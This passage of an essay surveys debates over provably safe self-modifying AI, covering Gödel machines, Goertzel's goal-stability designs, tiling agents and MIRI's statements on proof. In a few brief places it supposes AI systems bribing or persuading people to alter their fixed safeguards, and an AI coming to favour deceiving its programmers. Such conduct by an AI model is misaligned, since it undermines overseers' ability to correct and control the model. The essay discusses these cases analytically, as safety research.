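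Goertzel had considered this idea by 2006. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, lists a paper of his from that year whose title refers to limitations on AI friendliness "imposed by the complexity of the world".

He also doubted that anyone could define "safety" or "Friendliness" as a precise goal that a proof could use, since human values are fuzzy and keep changing. This is a problem with the specification, so better knowledge of the world would not solve it.

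Goertzel then set these worries aside and asked whether, given some reasonable assumptions about physics and the environment, a designer could prove in advance that an AGI would never veer too far from its initial goal. He very much doubted it, except for designs that need far too much computing power to build. He strongly suspected that any system with a high level of general intelligence and realistic resources would have "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". He based this suspicion on neuroscience and his own practical and theoretical experience of designing AGI, and didn't claim to have shown it was true.

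Unpredictability alone does not rule out a theorem, as the example of the robot with the speed limiter showed. But the proof about the limiter is easy because it concerns only a few protected lines of code. Learning, planning and self-modification all affect whether a system stays close to its goal, so there may be no small piece of code for the engineer to reason about. Goertzel's objection is therefore weak against narrow limits on behavior, but much stronger against the guarantee that interested the Institute most.

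### Symbols and the things they stand for

A year earlier, an online discussion had covered a talk that the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord gave at one of Goertzel's AGI conferences. Phil Goetz, who attended, reported that Bringsjord considered an AI safe only if it was a logic system with a consistent logic, because people could then verify that certain undesirable statements were false in the system. According to Goetz, the AI builders in the room found this laughable and even insulting, because Bringsjord was telling them to go back to 1960 and retry what they had spent decades failing at. Goetz clearly disliked the proposal, so his summary may be unfair to it.

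Yudkowsky replied that the critics were confusing logic-based AI with logical proofs about AI. He argued that people can prove important things about an AI whose structure is not purely logical, so the failure of logic-based AI is weak evidence about the prospects for proof. He rejected the claim that *only* a logic system could be safe, but he was also doubtful of any humans who tried to start recursive self-modification without a logical proof of correctness.

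The reply, apparently from Goetz again, was that Bringsjord had been talking about the logical correctness of human-level statements about the world. Even if the logic is correct, there is no correct and consistent mapping from the analog world to symbolic descriptions and back. A mapping that works 99.99 percent of the time isn't good enough for a proof.

Both were right, because they were discussing different kinds of theorem. The proof about the speed limiter concerns numbers that the program sends to the motors, and it needs no mapping from the world to symbols at all. A proof that the robot never runs into a patient does need one, because somewhere in the program a symbol has to stand for patients, and the symbol has to be present when a patient is. If the robot classifies ten thousand scenes, each with an independent 99.99 percent chance of being right, the chance that it gets them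 all right is

$$0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

It will probably make at least one mistake. The designers can still assume an error rate in the theorem, as the engineer did with the sensor's half-degree error, and prove that collisions are rare. But the 99.99 percent figure has to come from measurement, and it holds only for scenes like those measured.

A logic system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, but a consistent system can still have false axioms. If its axioms include "everyone in the corridor is wearing a hospital wristband", it may consistently prove that nobody without a wristband will ever be in the robot's way. When a visitor without a wristband arrives, the axiom is false, even though the proof contains no mistake. The truth of the axioms therefore matters as well as their consistency, but the theorem for the most ambitious self-modifying machine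 design of that period assumed only consistency.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software has two parts, an ordinary problem solver that deals with the environment and a proof searcher that runs through possible proofs. The machine's goal is a utility function $u$, typically the reward that it expects to collect between now and the end of its life:

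$$u = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds. The machine is given only a set $M$ of possible distributions that contains $\mu$.

The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep running the present one}).$$

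The machine switches to a new program when it finds a proof that switching now is better than keeping the present one. The optimality theorem states that any such switch is "globally optimal". The argument for this is sound, but the claim is much weaker than the phrase suggests. If the machine kept its present program, it would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better than keeping the present program therefore also shows that it is better than waiting. A change that passes this test is also good on balance for all the later changes it affects, because the machine's utility already counts their consequences.

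The machine needs axioms about itself and its surroundings to prove anything of the kind. Schmidhuber lists hardware axioms, which describe how each operation changes the computer's memory, along with axioms for the rewards, the utility function and the initial state of the program. The machine also has standard axioms for arithmetic and probability, and environment axioms, which restrict how the world can respond to its outputs. The environment axioms can be very weak, such as that the responses follow some computable probability distribution, or as strong as the assumption that the environment is completely predictable. Schmidhuber points out that all such assumptions can be written in formal logic, but writing an assumption in formal logic doesn't show that it is true.

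The theorem is relative to all of this. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, but not that they are true. Suppose that a hospital's delivery robot is a Gödel machine whose utility is the number of parcels it delivers. It has time for 900 trips a month because it spends a tenth of its working hours comparing the ramp with the lift. A rewrite that deleted the comparison and always used the ramp would allow 1,000 trips. The axioms state that the ramp works nine times out of ten and the lift six times out of ten. The present program would take the ramp anyway and deliver 810 parcels, while the rewritten one would deliver 900. If no better rewrite exists, waiting would only delay the change and reduce the total. The machine therefore proves that the rewrite is useful and adopts it, which removes its ability to choose between the ramp and the lift.

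Now suppose the ramp already has its slippery new floor and works only two times in ten. The rewritten robot delivers 200 parcels a month. The old program would have moved to the lift after a few failures and delivered nearly 540. The proof is still valid, and switching programs is still optimal relative to the axioms.

Weaker axioms would have been safer. Let $r$ be the ramp's success rate and $l$ the lift's, and suppose that the old program soon finds out which is better. The rewrite is an improvement whenever

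$$1000\,r > 900\,\max(r, l),$$

which holds whenever $r > 0.9\,l$. So the axioms do not need exact success rates. They only need to guarantee that the ramp works more than nine tenths as often as the lift. That is much easier to believe than the original pair of numbers, but on the new floor it is false too. If the axioms say nothing at all about $r$ and $l$, the machine can't prove that the rewrite is useful, so it keeps the comparison and does well on any floor.

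A Gödel machine that knows little about its environment is therefore cautious, which is an attraction of the design, but it is also less able to improve itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because, as Gödel showed, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. A designer who wants faster improvement will be tempted to add stronger axioms about the environment, but each one is another assumption that could be false, in which case the theorem might not hold in the real world.

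The machine can learn to a limited extent. One of its instructions turns the current contents of part of its memory into a theorem, so it can reason from its sensor readings. In the sunlit room, this would give it the true theorem that the input reads 24 degrees, but no theorem about the air.

A false axiom about the environment can even make the machine's logic inconsistent. Suppose the machine has an axiom that the input never exceeds 22, but then observes an input of 24. The axiom and the observation contradict each other, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. The proof searcher could then prove that any rewrite is an improvement, including one that erases the whole program. The optimality theorem excludes this case by assuming consistency, but whether the axioms remain consistent with future inputs depends on the world. Designers can avoid the problem by giving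 every possible reading a probability above zero, but then the axioms rule nothing out.

Even with true axioms, the theorem doesn't guarantee safety, because it holds for any formalizable utility function. A machine that maximizes parcels will approve any rewrite that brings more parcels, even one that harms the patients.

### Goertzel's Chinese parent

Goertzel thought the Gödel machine was obviously infeasible and looked for something a programmer might build. "*Chinese Parent Theorem*" (Goertzel, March 2010) sketches a design that he thought he could prove *steadfast*, meaning that it would go on pursuing the same goals over a long period. The name comes from a Chinese friend's remark that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals.

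The parent in the design is a Goal Evaluator, a component outside the rest of the system that scores every possible future by how well it fulfills the goal. A Searcher looks for new programs that might run the system, and a Predictor estimates how likely each of them is to lead to each future. A fixed program, the Metaprogram, then installs the candidate $p$ with the highest expected score,

$$\sum_{W} \Pr(W \mid p)\, g(W),$$

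where $W$ ranges over possible futures and $g(W)$ is the Goal Evaluator's score. The system can also replace its Predictor. A fixed Tester decides which Predictor is best by checking how well each would have forecast the system's recorded past.

Goertzel added the survival of this arrangement to the goal. He then conjectured that the system would keep its architecture while trying to achieve its goal, provided that the Goal Evaluator does its job correctly and "no one messes with the underlying hardware". He had got partway through a proof, which seemed to be going well, but he published only the conjecture. Goertzel (2008) had acknowledged that the equations in an earlier paper on goal drift only expressed speculative ideas and that he had not come close to proving them.

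If the Goal Evaluator is wrong, the system will steadfastly pursue the wrong goal. Goertzel thought that keeping a formally defined goal intact was probably not so hard if the designers placed modest limits on self-modification. He thought the hard part was building an evaluator that could revise the goal correctly as the world changed, while preserving its spirit. An evaluator built on the same plan as the system would need its own evaluator, and the series would have to end with an evaluator of a different kind, perhaps a human.

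The assumption about hardware is harder to interpret. If "no one" includes the AGI, the assumption already contains much of the conclusion, because the fixed parts stay the same if nothing changes them. If it excludes the AGI, the architecture's survival depends on the Predictor. Suppose the Searcher finds a power-saving program that has a one in three chance of overheating and corrupting the Goal Evaluator's memory, but the Predictor estimates the chance at one in ten thousand. The Metaprogram installs the program, the memory is corrupted, and the parent is lost, even though keeping it was one of the system's goals.

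The Tester can't be relied on to prevent this, because it scores Predictors only against the historical record. Two Predictors that give the same forecasts for everything in the record must get the same score, even if they disagree completely about what happens when the memory gets hot. So on this reading the conjecture needs the further assumption that the Predictor is accurate about futures unlike anything in the record. This is an assumption about the world, and testing against old data can't establish it.

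*GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) develops a closely related design of the same name at greater length. It offers an "informal but careful argument" that the design may preserve its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. Goertzel said he was aiming for a system that would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive", which is much weaker than a guarantee. In the 2010 IEET essay he had called GOLEM a possible path to a provably safe AGI, and closer to one than anything the Institute had made public, but too wasteful of computing power to be practical. Replacing its exhaustive searches with quicker, rougher methods would reduce the computing power it needs. But he had admitted in March that nobody knew how strong the assumptions about those methods would have to be to prove any interesting theorem.

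By 2024 Goertzel had given up on the parent's central idea. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) considers several ways to keep an AGI's goals stable, including making some components unchangeable and having one AI guard another. He had a strong feeling that none of them would work for systems at or beyond the human level. He argued that the adaptable parts of a system would find ways around the fixed parts, and that an AGI could ask, bribe or negotiate with other people or machines to change the "unchangeable" parts. If he is right, the assumption that nobody interferes with the hardware is most likely to fail for the systems that made the theorem seem necessary. A sufficiently persuasive robot could likewise talk a technician into altering the speed limiter's code.

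His new approach gives the system *metagoals*, which are goals about how its goals should change. The mathematics comes from fixed-point theorems. Let $x$ describe the system as a probability distribution over its possible states, let $F(x)$ be the distribution after one round of self-modification, and let $d$ measure the distance between two distributions. If there is a number $c < 1$ such that

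$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c\, d(x, y)$$

for all $x$ and $y$, then repeated rounds bring the system ever closer to a single fixed point, a distribution that $F$ leaves unchanged. With $c = 0.9$, fifty rounds shrink the distance to the fixed point to about half a percent of what it was, or less.

The result depends on the condition on $c$, which is partly an assumption about the world, because what the system encounters affects how it changes. If each round instead multiplied distances by 1.02, two slightly different versions of the system would be about 2.7 times as far apart after fifty rounds. If the surroundings change, $F$ may change too, and its fixed point can move.

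In the textbook form of the theorem, every starting point leads to the same fixed point, so two systems that began with opposite goals but changed according to the same $F$ would end up alike. The theorem therefore shows that goals settle down, but a designer who wants them to settle where they started must build the original goals into $F$. Goertzel describes his proofs as rough sketches and hopes to bias AGI systems strongly toward their creators' guidelines, without giving absolute guarantees.

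### Agents that act only on proof

The Institute's own work on self-modification took the opposite course and kept the demand for proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats itself like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent that reasons in a formal theory $T$ performs an action $b$ only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal $G$:

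$$T \vdash (b \to G).$$

An agent usually can't foresee every situation its successor will meet, because the successor will learn things the agent doesn't know. The agent therefore can't check each of the successor's actions in advance. To trust the successor, it has to prove in general that whenever the successor proves that an action achieves the goal, the action does achieve it.

This is where the most straightforward version breaks down. Write $\text{Prov}_T(\varphi)$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if

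$$T \vdash \text{Prov}_T(\varphi) \to \varphi, \quad\text{then}\quad T \vdash \varphi.$$

Suppose that the successor also reasons in $T$, and let $\varphi$ be the statement that driving into a wall delivers the parcel. If the parent could prove that the successor's proofs are always right, it could prove that if $\varphi$ is provable in $T$, then $\varphi$ is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove $\varphi$. The same reasoning would let it prove that every other action delivers the parcel, so it would approve them all. A parent with a trustworthy theory therefore cannot trust all the proofs of a successor that uses the same theory. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory, but that successor can only trust one whose theory is weaker still.

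Most of the effort went into this problem of logic, which would arise even if the agent understood its world perfectly. But the rule for action also requires the agent to know a great deal about the world. The hospital robot can't prove that driving up the ramp will deliver the parcel, because the ramp sometimes fails. If it acts only on proof and its axioms are true, it will stay where it is. If the designers get it moving by adding the axiom that the ramp always works, it will act on proofs whose conclusions are sometimes false. Its successors will inherit that axiom along with the goal, and how such errors build up over a long series of self-modifications is a separate question.

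A less extreme option is to let the agent prove statements about probabilities, such as that the parcel will arrive with probability at least 0.85. The robot could then move without assuming that ramps are perfect, but the probability would still need a basis.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop the demand for proof. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. They sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, which choose the action with the best average outcome according to their own probabilities. Such an agent can approve a successor without proving that the successor will succeed, but the assumption about the world is now in the agent's probabilities instead of its axioms. An agent that overrates the ramp may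 build successors that also overrate it, and if the results hold, it will be right to trust them, judged by its own probabilities.

### A computer inside the Game of Life

A thought experiment from 2010 removes all uncertainty about physics by using the Game of Life, a simulated world made of a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At each time step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules are the complete physics of the world, and they allow patterns of cells to work as a computer.

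The program on the computer contains a goal and a description of its world, including itself. It looks for a number that it can prove will bring the goal about when written into a certain part of its memory. The number controls a pair of "guns", patterns that fire streams of small moving patterns, which can collide to build things. If the goal is an empty universe, the program may find a number that makes the guns destroy everything, including the computer. If the goal is to move an unknown object 100 cells to the right, the program will have to build something that can detect what the object is. The inventor of the thought experiment was surprised that it would build sensors without being programmed to seek them.

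In this world, a proof can establish what will happen, because the model in the proof is the world itself. For example, a square block of four live cells, with nothing else alive anywhere, never changes. Each live cell has three live neighbors, so it survives. No dead cell has more than two live neighbors, so none comes to life. The block is therefore the same at the next tick, and the same argument applies at every later tick.

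Besides the rules, the theorem assumes that the rest of the grid is empty. If something is moving toward the block, the block may not last. But the prover doesn't need to know the whole grid, because effects in the Game of Life travel at most one cell per tick. If the block has a thousand empty cells on every side, it will survive for a thousand ticks, whatever lies beyond them. In the task of moving an unknown object, the object could be any stable pattern that fits in a known rectangle, so the proof has to cover every such pattern. When the laws are known, partial ignorance of the facts only makes the theorem more complicated or shortens the time for which it holds.

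The inventor agreed that an AI with perfect knowledge of physics and a proof checker would settle the matter, because mathematics stays true even after a trillion steps. A critic objected that such an AI might fill the universe with machinery for working on the problem and kill everyone before it reached a decision. This is a fair warning about goals that cover only the final result, and the remedy is a better specification. However, the inventor conceded that unknown physics could have exactly the properties that would ruin everything.

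A proof's guarantee can fail even in a world that isn't malicious. In one variant of the Game of Life, a live cell survives only if exactly two of its neighbors are alive, rather than two or three. Suppose an observer in this world has spent a million ticks watching "blinkers", rows of three live cells that flip between horizontal and vertical. The middle cell of a blinker has two live neighbors and each end cell has one. The two rules differ only for live cells with three live neighbors, so she has no evidence to tell them apart. If she assumes the usual rule, she can prove that a block, a two-by-two square of live cells, will last forever. But each cell in a block has three live neighbors, so when she builds one, it disappears at the next tick.

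She would not have discovered the danger by studying blinkers for longer, because no live cell in a blinker has three live neighbors. She would have had to build a pattern containing such a cell, and so take the risk before she could learn about it. Later proposals to verify an AI against a world model face the same difficulty, because someone has to choose the model's rule.

The critic also objected that uncertainty is rarely a reason to think an optimal decision is impossible, because one can make the best decision given the uncertainty. If the observer had given the usual rule a probability of 0.999 and the other rule 0.001, building the block might well have been the best choice given those probabilities. She could then have proved that it was, but the block would still have vanished.

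## How much had the Singularity Institute already conceded?

The observer in the Game of Life made the best choice she could and still lost her block. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described reaching a similar view of his own plans. He wrote that even if someone had an argument that an action was the best one available, Nature was "still allowed to say 'So what?' and kill you". He posted this on 30 September 2008, two years before Goertzel's essay on the "Scary Idea" and three and a half years before Wang's dialogue with Muehlhauser.

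So the critics may have been attacking a position that the Institute did not hold. Whether they were depends on who made each admission and when. An admission could be a retreat only if it came after the criticism, and a blog comment doesn't commit an organization the way its own published report does.

### Honest mistakes in 2001

In June 2001, the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a report of about 280 pages. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by the machine's actions, which should benefit humans and not harm them. He added that even external behavior mattered only for its results, and that the AI's internal workings mattered because they produce those results. By this definition, an AI that has excellent goals but floods a town through ignorance has failed.

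He distinguished failures of that kind from failures of the goal system. An AI's "supergoals" (his word for, roughly, final goals) can go wrong if something alters them or if the AI misunderstands them. In what he called a "non-malicious" mistake, the AI has the right supergoals but fails to achieve them. He listed possible causes including factual errors, too little understanding to predict side effects, and not looking far enough ahead.

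One of his examples is an AI holding a refrigerator. To avoid dropping it on somebody, the AI must know that heavy objects fall, that being hit by one injures people, and that injury is bad. It also needs enough computing power to work out what will happen if it lets go. Before any of this, it has to notice that dropping a refrigerator deserves more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. If it treats the action as trivial, it will never use its good intentions or its knowledge of gravity. This is the ignorance argument that Wang made eleven years later, and the part about limited computing power is close to AIKR.

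Yudkowsky did not find such mistakes very frightening, however, because an AI that still wants to be Friendly will regret the damage, look for the cause and correct it, making the next mistake less likely. He also expected mistakes to become rarer as the AI became more intelligent, and thought it "quite possible" that an AI of human intelligence or above would no longer make large ones. But he did not rely on this. If an AI ever had the power to do real damage but not the judgment to avoid it, he wanted it to put off any potentially dangerous action until its software or hardware had improved, even if that took years.

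This is sensible advice, but it has a gap. Learning from a mistake requires the mistake to leave something behind, and some don't. Putting off dangerous actions requires knowing which actions are dangerous, which is exactly what the AI with the refrigerator might get wrong. More intelligence should help with both problems, though nobody can say in advance how much. So Yudkowsky granted in 2001 that ignorance could cause harm, and disputed only that it would remain a serious problem in a very capable machine. Muehlhauser took much the same position in 2012 with *Super Mario Bros.*

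The report also anticipated the drift argument. In the design that Yudkowsky favored, a derived goal is desirable only because the AI believes that it leads to a final goal. Take curiosity. The programmers tell the AI, with 98 percent confidence, that exploring produces a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries. Yudkowsky worked out how that confidence would fall if every try failed, and his figures match a simple model in which the only alternative is that exploring never pays. After $n$ failures in a row, the AI's confidence is

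$$P_n = \frac{0.98 \times 0.999^n}{0.98 \times 0.999^n + 0.02}.$$

It drops to 97 percent after 416 failures and to 10 percent only after 6,086. The AI can therefore keep exploring through thousands of failures, much as a person who loved exploring would, but it does so because it expects exploring to be useful. If it loses that belief completely, it has no reason to explore.

Wang thought that tracking every link between its goals would take NARS too much computation. Yudkowsky thought that on fast silicon hardware an AI could recheck the whole chain of goals before each major action at a "computationally trivial cost". If that proved too hopeful, the AI could use approximations, provided that it treated a goal that had outlived its reason as a malfunction. He even challenged his readers with the claim that a well-designed AI of this kind would never run more than 1 percent slower than one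 whose desires spread by association, where a liking for thunder might lead to a liking for lightning. This was a bold claim about machines that nobody had built, but it means that he and Wang really disagreed about drift, partly over how much computation the checking would take and partly over whether alienated goals are a fault at all.

Proof had almost no role in the 2001 design. Yudkowsky quoted a "Law of Pragmatism" from another of his 2001 papers, according to which any form of cognition that has a provably correct implementation "is too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". He also wrote that a general intelligence does not break down at the first error, as a formal system does. Two contradictory facts make a mathematical system collapse, but a person who discovers the contradiction just deals with it. Wang could have accepted most of this argument. The Gödel machine with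 its false axiom about sensor readings has the weakness Yudkowsky described.

Yudkowsky also did not assume that the machine or its makers would be reliable. He wanted Friendliness to survive radiation that flips bits in the computer's memory and "any number of programming errors". He called programmer error "nearly certain" and told designers to allow for fundamental philosophical errors as well as slips in the code. The report describes a "perfect" Friendly AI that creates zero risk, but he introduced this as an exercise in imagining the ideal and then told readers he was leaving it behind.

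### "Provably correct" in 2008

Within a few years Yudkowsky had changed his mind about proof, and by 2005 he was hoping for "provably correct rewrites" in a mailing-list message. The phrases that caused the most trouble came from late 2008, and Muehlhauser later collected them for MIRI. In an October post, Yudkowsky used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. In a comment that month he wrote of a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". In December he described programmers with a deep understanding of intelligence who would create a mind that could modify itself with "deterministic precision", so that each change was provably correct or at least provably not catastrophic. He saw no other way to hit a target as narrow as Friendly AI.

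In both the comment and the December post, the proof is about self-modification. Such a proof compares a program with its successor and can succeed without any assumptions about the outside world. But the October phrase applies "provably correct" to Friendly AI itself, which the 2001 report had defined by what happens to people.

Yudkowsky used "unFriendly" to describe an AI's behavior as well as its goals. In November 2008, he debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson had used "unfriendly" of any innovation that let one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he used "unFriendly" to refer to "terminal values and to final behaviors". Terminal values are final goals inside the machine, while final behaviors are outside it. Someone who read "provably correct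 Friendly AI" as a promise about behavior was therefore following Yudkowsky's own usage.

Some readers did take the standard to be something like that. Under Yudkowsky's post saying that Nature was allowed to kill you, one joked that you would need a mathematical demonstration that your novel was "infallibly Great" before you could be sure it wouldn't destroy the world. Another asked whether the same reasoning would hold back any powerful technology until it was "provably, 100% safe". Goertzel, who also commented there, wrote in *Chinese Parent Theorem* in March 2010 of the problem that Yudkowsky "has described as 'provably Friendly AI'". Muehlhauser searched in 2013 for a case of Yudkowsky using those exact words and found none, so Goertzel may have been paraphrasing. If so, he paraphrased closely, dropping only the word "correct". By October 2010, Goertzel was writing of a "provably Friendly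 architecture", which at least makes the proof about the machine's internal design.

Yudkowsky's proposals from the same period suggest that he did not expect to be certain of an AI's goals. In *Ethical Injunctions* he described a goal system that "knows it's incomplete". Such an AI could keep a rule to shut itself down if it ever concludes that deceiving its programmers is right. While it is working properly, it has a reason to keep the rule, because it can see that such a conclusion would probably result from a malfunction. It can also see that a malfunctioning version of itself, if left to decide at the time, would probably choose not to shut down.

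An engineer who was confident of having proved the right goals would have little use for this rule. It also gives only limited protection against a wrong specification, because it responds only to a wish to deceive. An AI that openly announced a terrible plan would not trigger it.

### The reply to Karnofsky

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Institute. He thought that even if experts proved and checked a theory of Friendliness, the chance of a disastrous outcome would be above 90 percent. In his reply that June, Yudkowsky mostly discussed Karnofsky's suggestion that a "tool" that displays plans for people to consider might be safer than an agent that carries them out, but he turned to proof near the end.

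Yudkowsky wondered whether Karnofsky was relying on a common caricature of the Institute's work. In the caricature, researchers put all their effort into a carefully checked proof, which turns out to matter no more than a proof that a processor does arithmetic correctly if its transistors work as stated. Yudkowsky wrote that he had repeatedly given a different explanation. He had said that proving self-modification stable doesn't guarantee safety but means that the AI *might* work, whereas an attempt with no proofs at all is sure to end in doom. He suspected, but wasn't certain, that Goertzel had invented the caricature.

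He also thought that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing. He expected that the vast majority of goals that look plausible at first and that someone could prove stable would kill everyone. But he disputed Karnofsky's figure. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how anybody could know in advance that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people would fail to get them right.

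He plainly conceded here that proof is not sufficient, two months after Wang had argued that safety is an empirical matter. He claimed just as strongly that proof is necessary, but gave no argument for that at this point. "Repeatedly" is hard to check, but he could point to some earlier statements, including the Institute's 2010 paper, which expressed limited hope for guarantees about what an agent is trying to do.

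The reply is less clear about the world outside the machine. Yudkowsky listed a model of the world among the "magical" components of Karnofsky's imagined tool, meaning those that nobody had yet explained how to build. But when he discussed what could still go wrong after a successful proof, he wrote about goals and did not mention a mistaken model of the world.

### Muehlhauser's post of October 2013

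A year later, Muehlhauser addressed the question in a post on the MIRI website. He drew on cryptography, where people had been calling systems "provably secure" since Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979. Rabin's scheme is a simple example of what readers can miss when a system is described that way.

In the basic form of Rabin's cryptosystem, the sender turns a message into a number, squares it, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large public number $n$, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can easily find the square roots of the remainder, one of which is the message. Rabin proved that anyone who can find these roots without the primes can use them to factor $n$.

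The proof shows how to use the supposed root-finder to factor $n$. Suppose that $n$ is 77. An attacker picks the number 10, squares it to get 100, and divides by 77, which leaves 23. She then asks the root-finder for a square root of 23. It can return 10, 32, 45 or 67, because each leaves 23 when squared and divided by 77. If the answer is 45, she subtracts 10 and gets 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes. The answer 32 would give her the other prime, 11. The answers 10 and 67 don't give her a factor, so she tries again with a new number. Breaking the code is therefore at least as hard as factoring, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers.

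Muehlhauser gave three reasons why the term "provable security" is misleading. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the security rests on an unproved assumption. The formal requirements may leave out something that an attacker can do. The proof may also be wrong. A digital signature scheme from 2007 had an error in its four-page proof that its designers missed, and two years later other cryptographers showed that they could easily break the scheme.

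Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA system, soon found a case of incomplete requirements in Rabin's own scheme. An attacker might trick the legitimate user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice, which makes the user the root-finder. The attacker sends 23, gets back 45, and can then quickly compute the prime 7. This attack follows the same steps as the theorem's proof, so it breaks the system while the theorem remains true.

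Muehlhauser then applied the lesson to AI, arguing that no AGI could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that the specification of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the formal reasoning contains no errors. He expected friendliness to be harder to specify correctly than security, since it involves a lot of philosophy, which he thought humans were notoriously bad at.

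He gives only two limits for friendliness, although he had given three for cryptography. He leaves out the unproved assumption. Rabin's proof relied on an assumption about arithmetic, but a theorem about an AI's behavior would also need assumptions about floors, sensors, people and the rest of the world.

In cryptography, one can count a mistaken model of the world as a "wrong specification", because a formal definition of security normally includes what the attacker can do and observe. Muehlhauser put side-channel attacks in this category. A real computer uses power and gives off electromagnetic radiation as it runs, and an attacker who measures these can sometimes break a system that is secure on paper. The proof covers only the abstract computation and leaves out these physical effects, so the fault is in the model of the world. Muehlhauser was clearly aware that such faults exist.

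But he described the specification of friendliness as a statement of everything people care about, which makes it a matter of values. The household with the thermostat knew it cared about a warm room, but that didn't keep the sun off the sensor. His examples therefore imply the problem of an incomplete world model, though he left it off his list. This looks like an oversight rather than a disagreement, but it is unfortunate because Wang's ignorance argument had been about this problem.

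The world was easy to leave out, and it also went unmentioned in another online discussion of proofs and Friendly AI. A participant there feared that researchers would prove a design safe and then find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of "safety". These are the same two limits, also drawn from cryptography. When someone asked why such proofs should be less reliable than ordinary proofs about algorithms, the participant replied that algorithms are easier to test and that it is easier to state what makes one correct. Friendliness seemed likely to be worse than cryptography in both respects.

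### The note and its addition

The most direct answer to Wang is in one of the post's notes. Muehlhauser wrote there that the Institute's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people so often took them to mean a 100 percent guarantee. He thought it likely that Yudkowsky, if he had ever used the phrase, meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, "not proofs about its behavior in the physical world".

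This is nearly the distinction that Wang had drawn between theorems and empirical conclusions. Muehlhauser was writing eighteen months after the dialogue, and he was guessing at what Yudkowsky meant. But he thanked Yudkowsky for feedback on the post, so Yudkowsky had a chance to correct him.

In October 2014, after a reader sent him the phrases from 2008 and the message from 2005, Muehlhauser added to the note, agreeing that they could have contributed to the confusion. The passages also give his guess some support. Three of the four are about self-improvement, self-modification or rewrites, and a proof that a rewrite is correct is naturally a proof about the inside of the machine. Only the October phrase is left unexplained. Still, Muehlhauser's own search had missed these passages, and it's hard to blame the critics for remembering them.

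The main text of the post also repeated Yudkowsky's two claims to Karnofsky, that a proved system might work and that an unproved one definitely won't. Muehlhauser called this "our message", so by then it was the Institute's position as well as its founder's.

### How much of the machine would the proofs cover?

In another note, Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute did not expect to verify an entire AGI, and might not need to. Early AGIs might have several layers of control, and perhaps only the "top" one would be suitable for proofs of correctness. He was referring to work by Michael Fisher and colleagues on layered agents, the kind of design that Dennis, Fisher and others had checked. In a hospital robot built this way, a verified top layer would always choose the route it believed to be best, but it would still send the robot up the slippery ramp.

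Yudkowsky said something similar that same month in a discussion with Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Amodei brought up vision systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands. He could imagine an AI that misperceives something, forms a wrong model of the world and acts unexpectedly, but he thought a capable AI would probably understand the limits of its own vision.

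Yudkowsky answered that he would be "basically happy" to attach such a module to a Friendly AI if it used a well-understood learning algorithm and handled beliefs, while other parts handled policies. He wanted much more rigor for anything that could change the system itself, because an error there could "twist the future purpose of the system". He regarded every self-modification as a potentially critical failure. His tolerance for present-day algorithms also depended on their current power. He said he would worry much more if somebody ran them on a computer the size of the moon.

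This is a reasonable way to divide scarce effort for someone who thinks, as he did in 2001, that an AI with good goals will recover from its factual mistakes. It also means that the part of the AI that learns about the world would have had the fewest proofs. By October 2013, the plan nearly matched the critics' complaint that no theorem would cover the AI's knowledge of the world.

Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, though he thought it was much harder. Engineers prove some properties, test some parts, and duplicate hardware so that cosmic rays don't ruin the mission. Steinhardt had suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted statistical guarantees altogether. According to the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them "to do what the guarantee actually says". A policy that has worked 10,000 times in simulation may fail on its first day in the real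 world, because real conditions aren't drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Wang and Goertzel had made much the same point about theorems. Yudkowsky was applying it to tests, and he presumably thought it held for proofs too.

### The record, point by point

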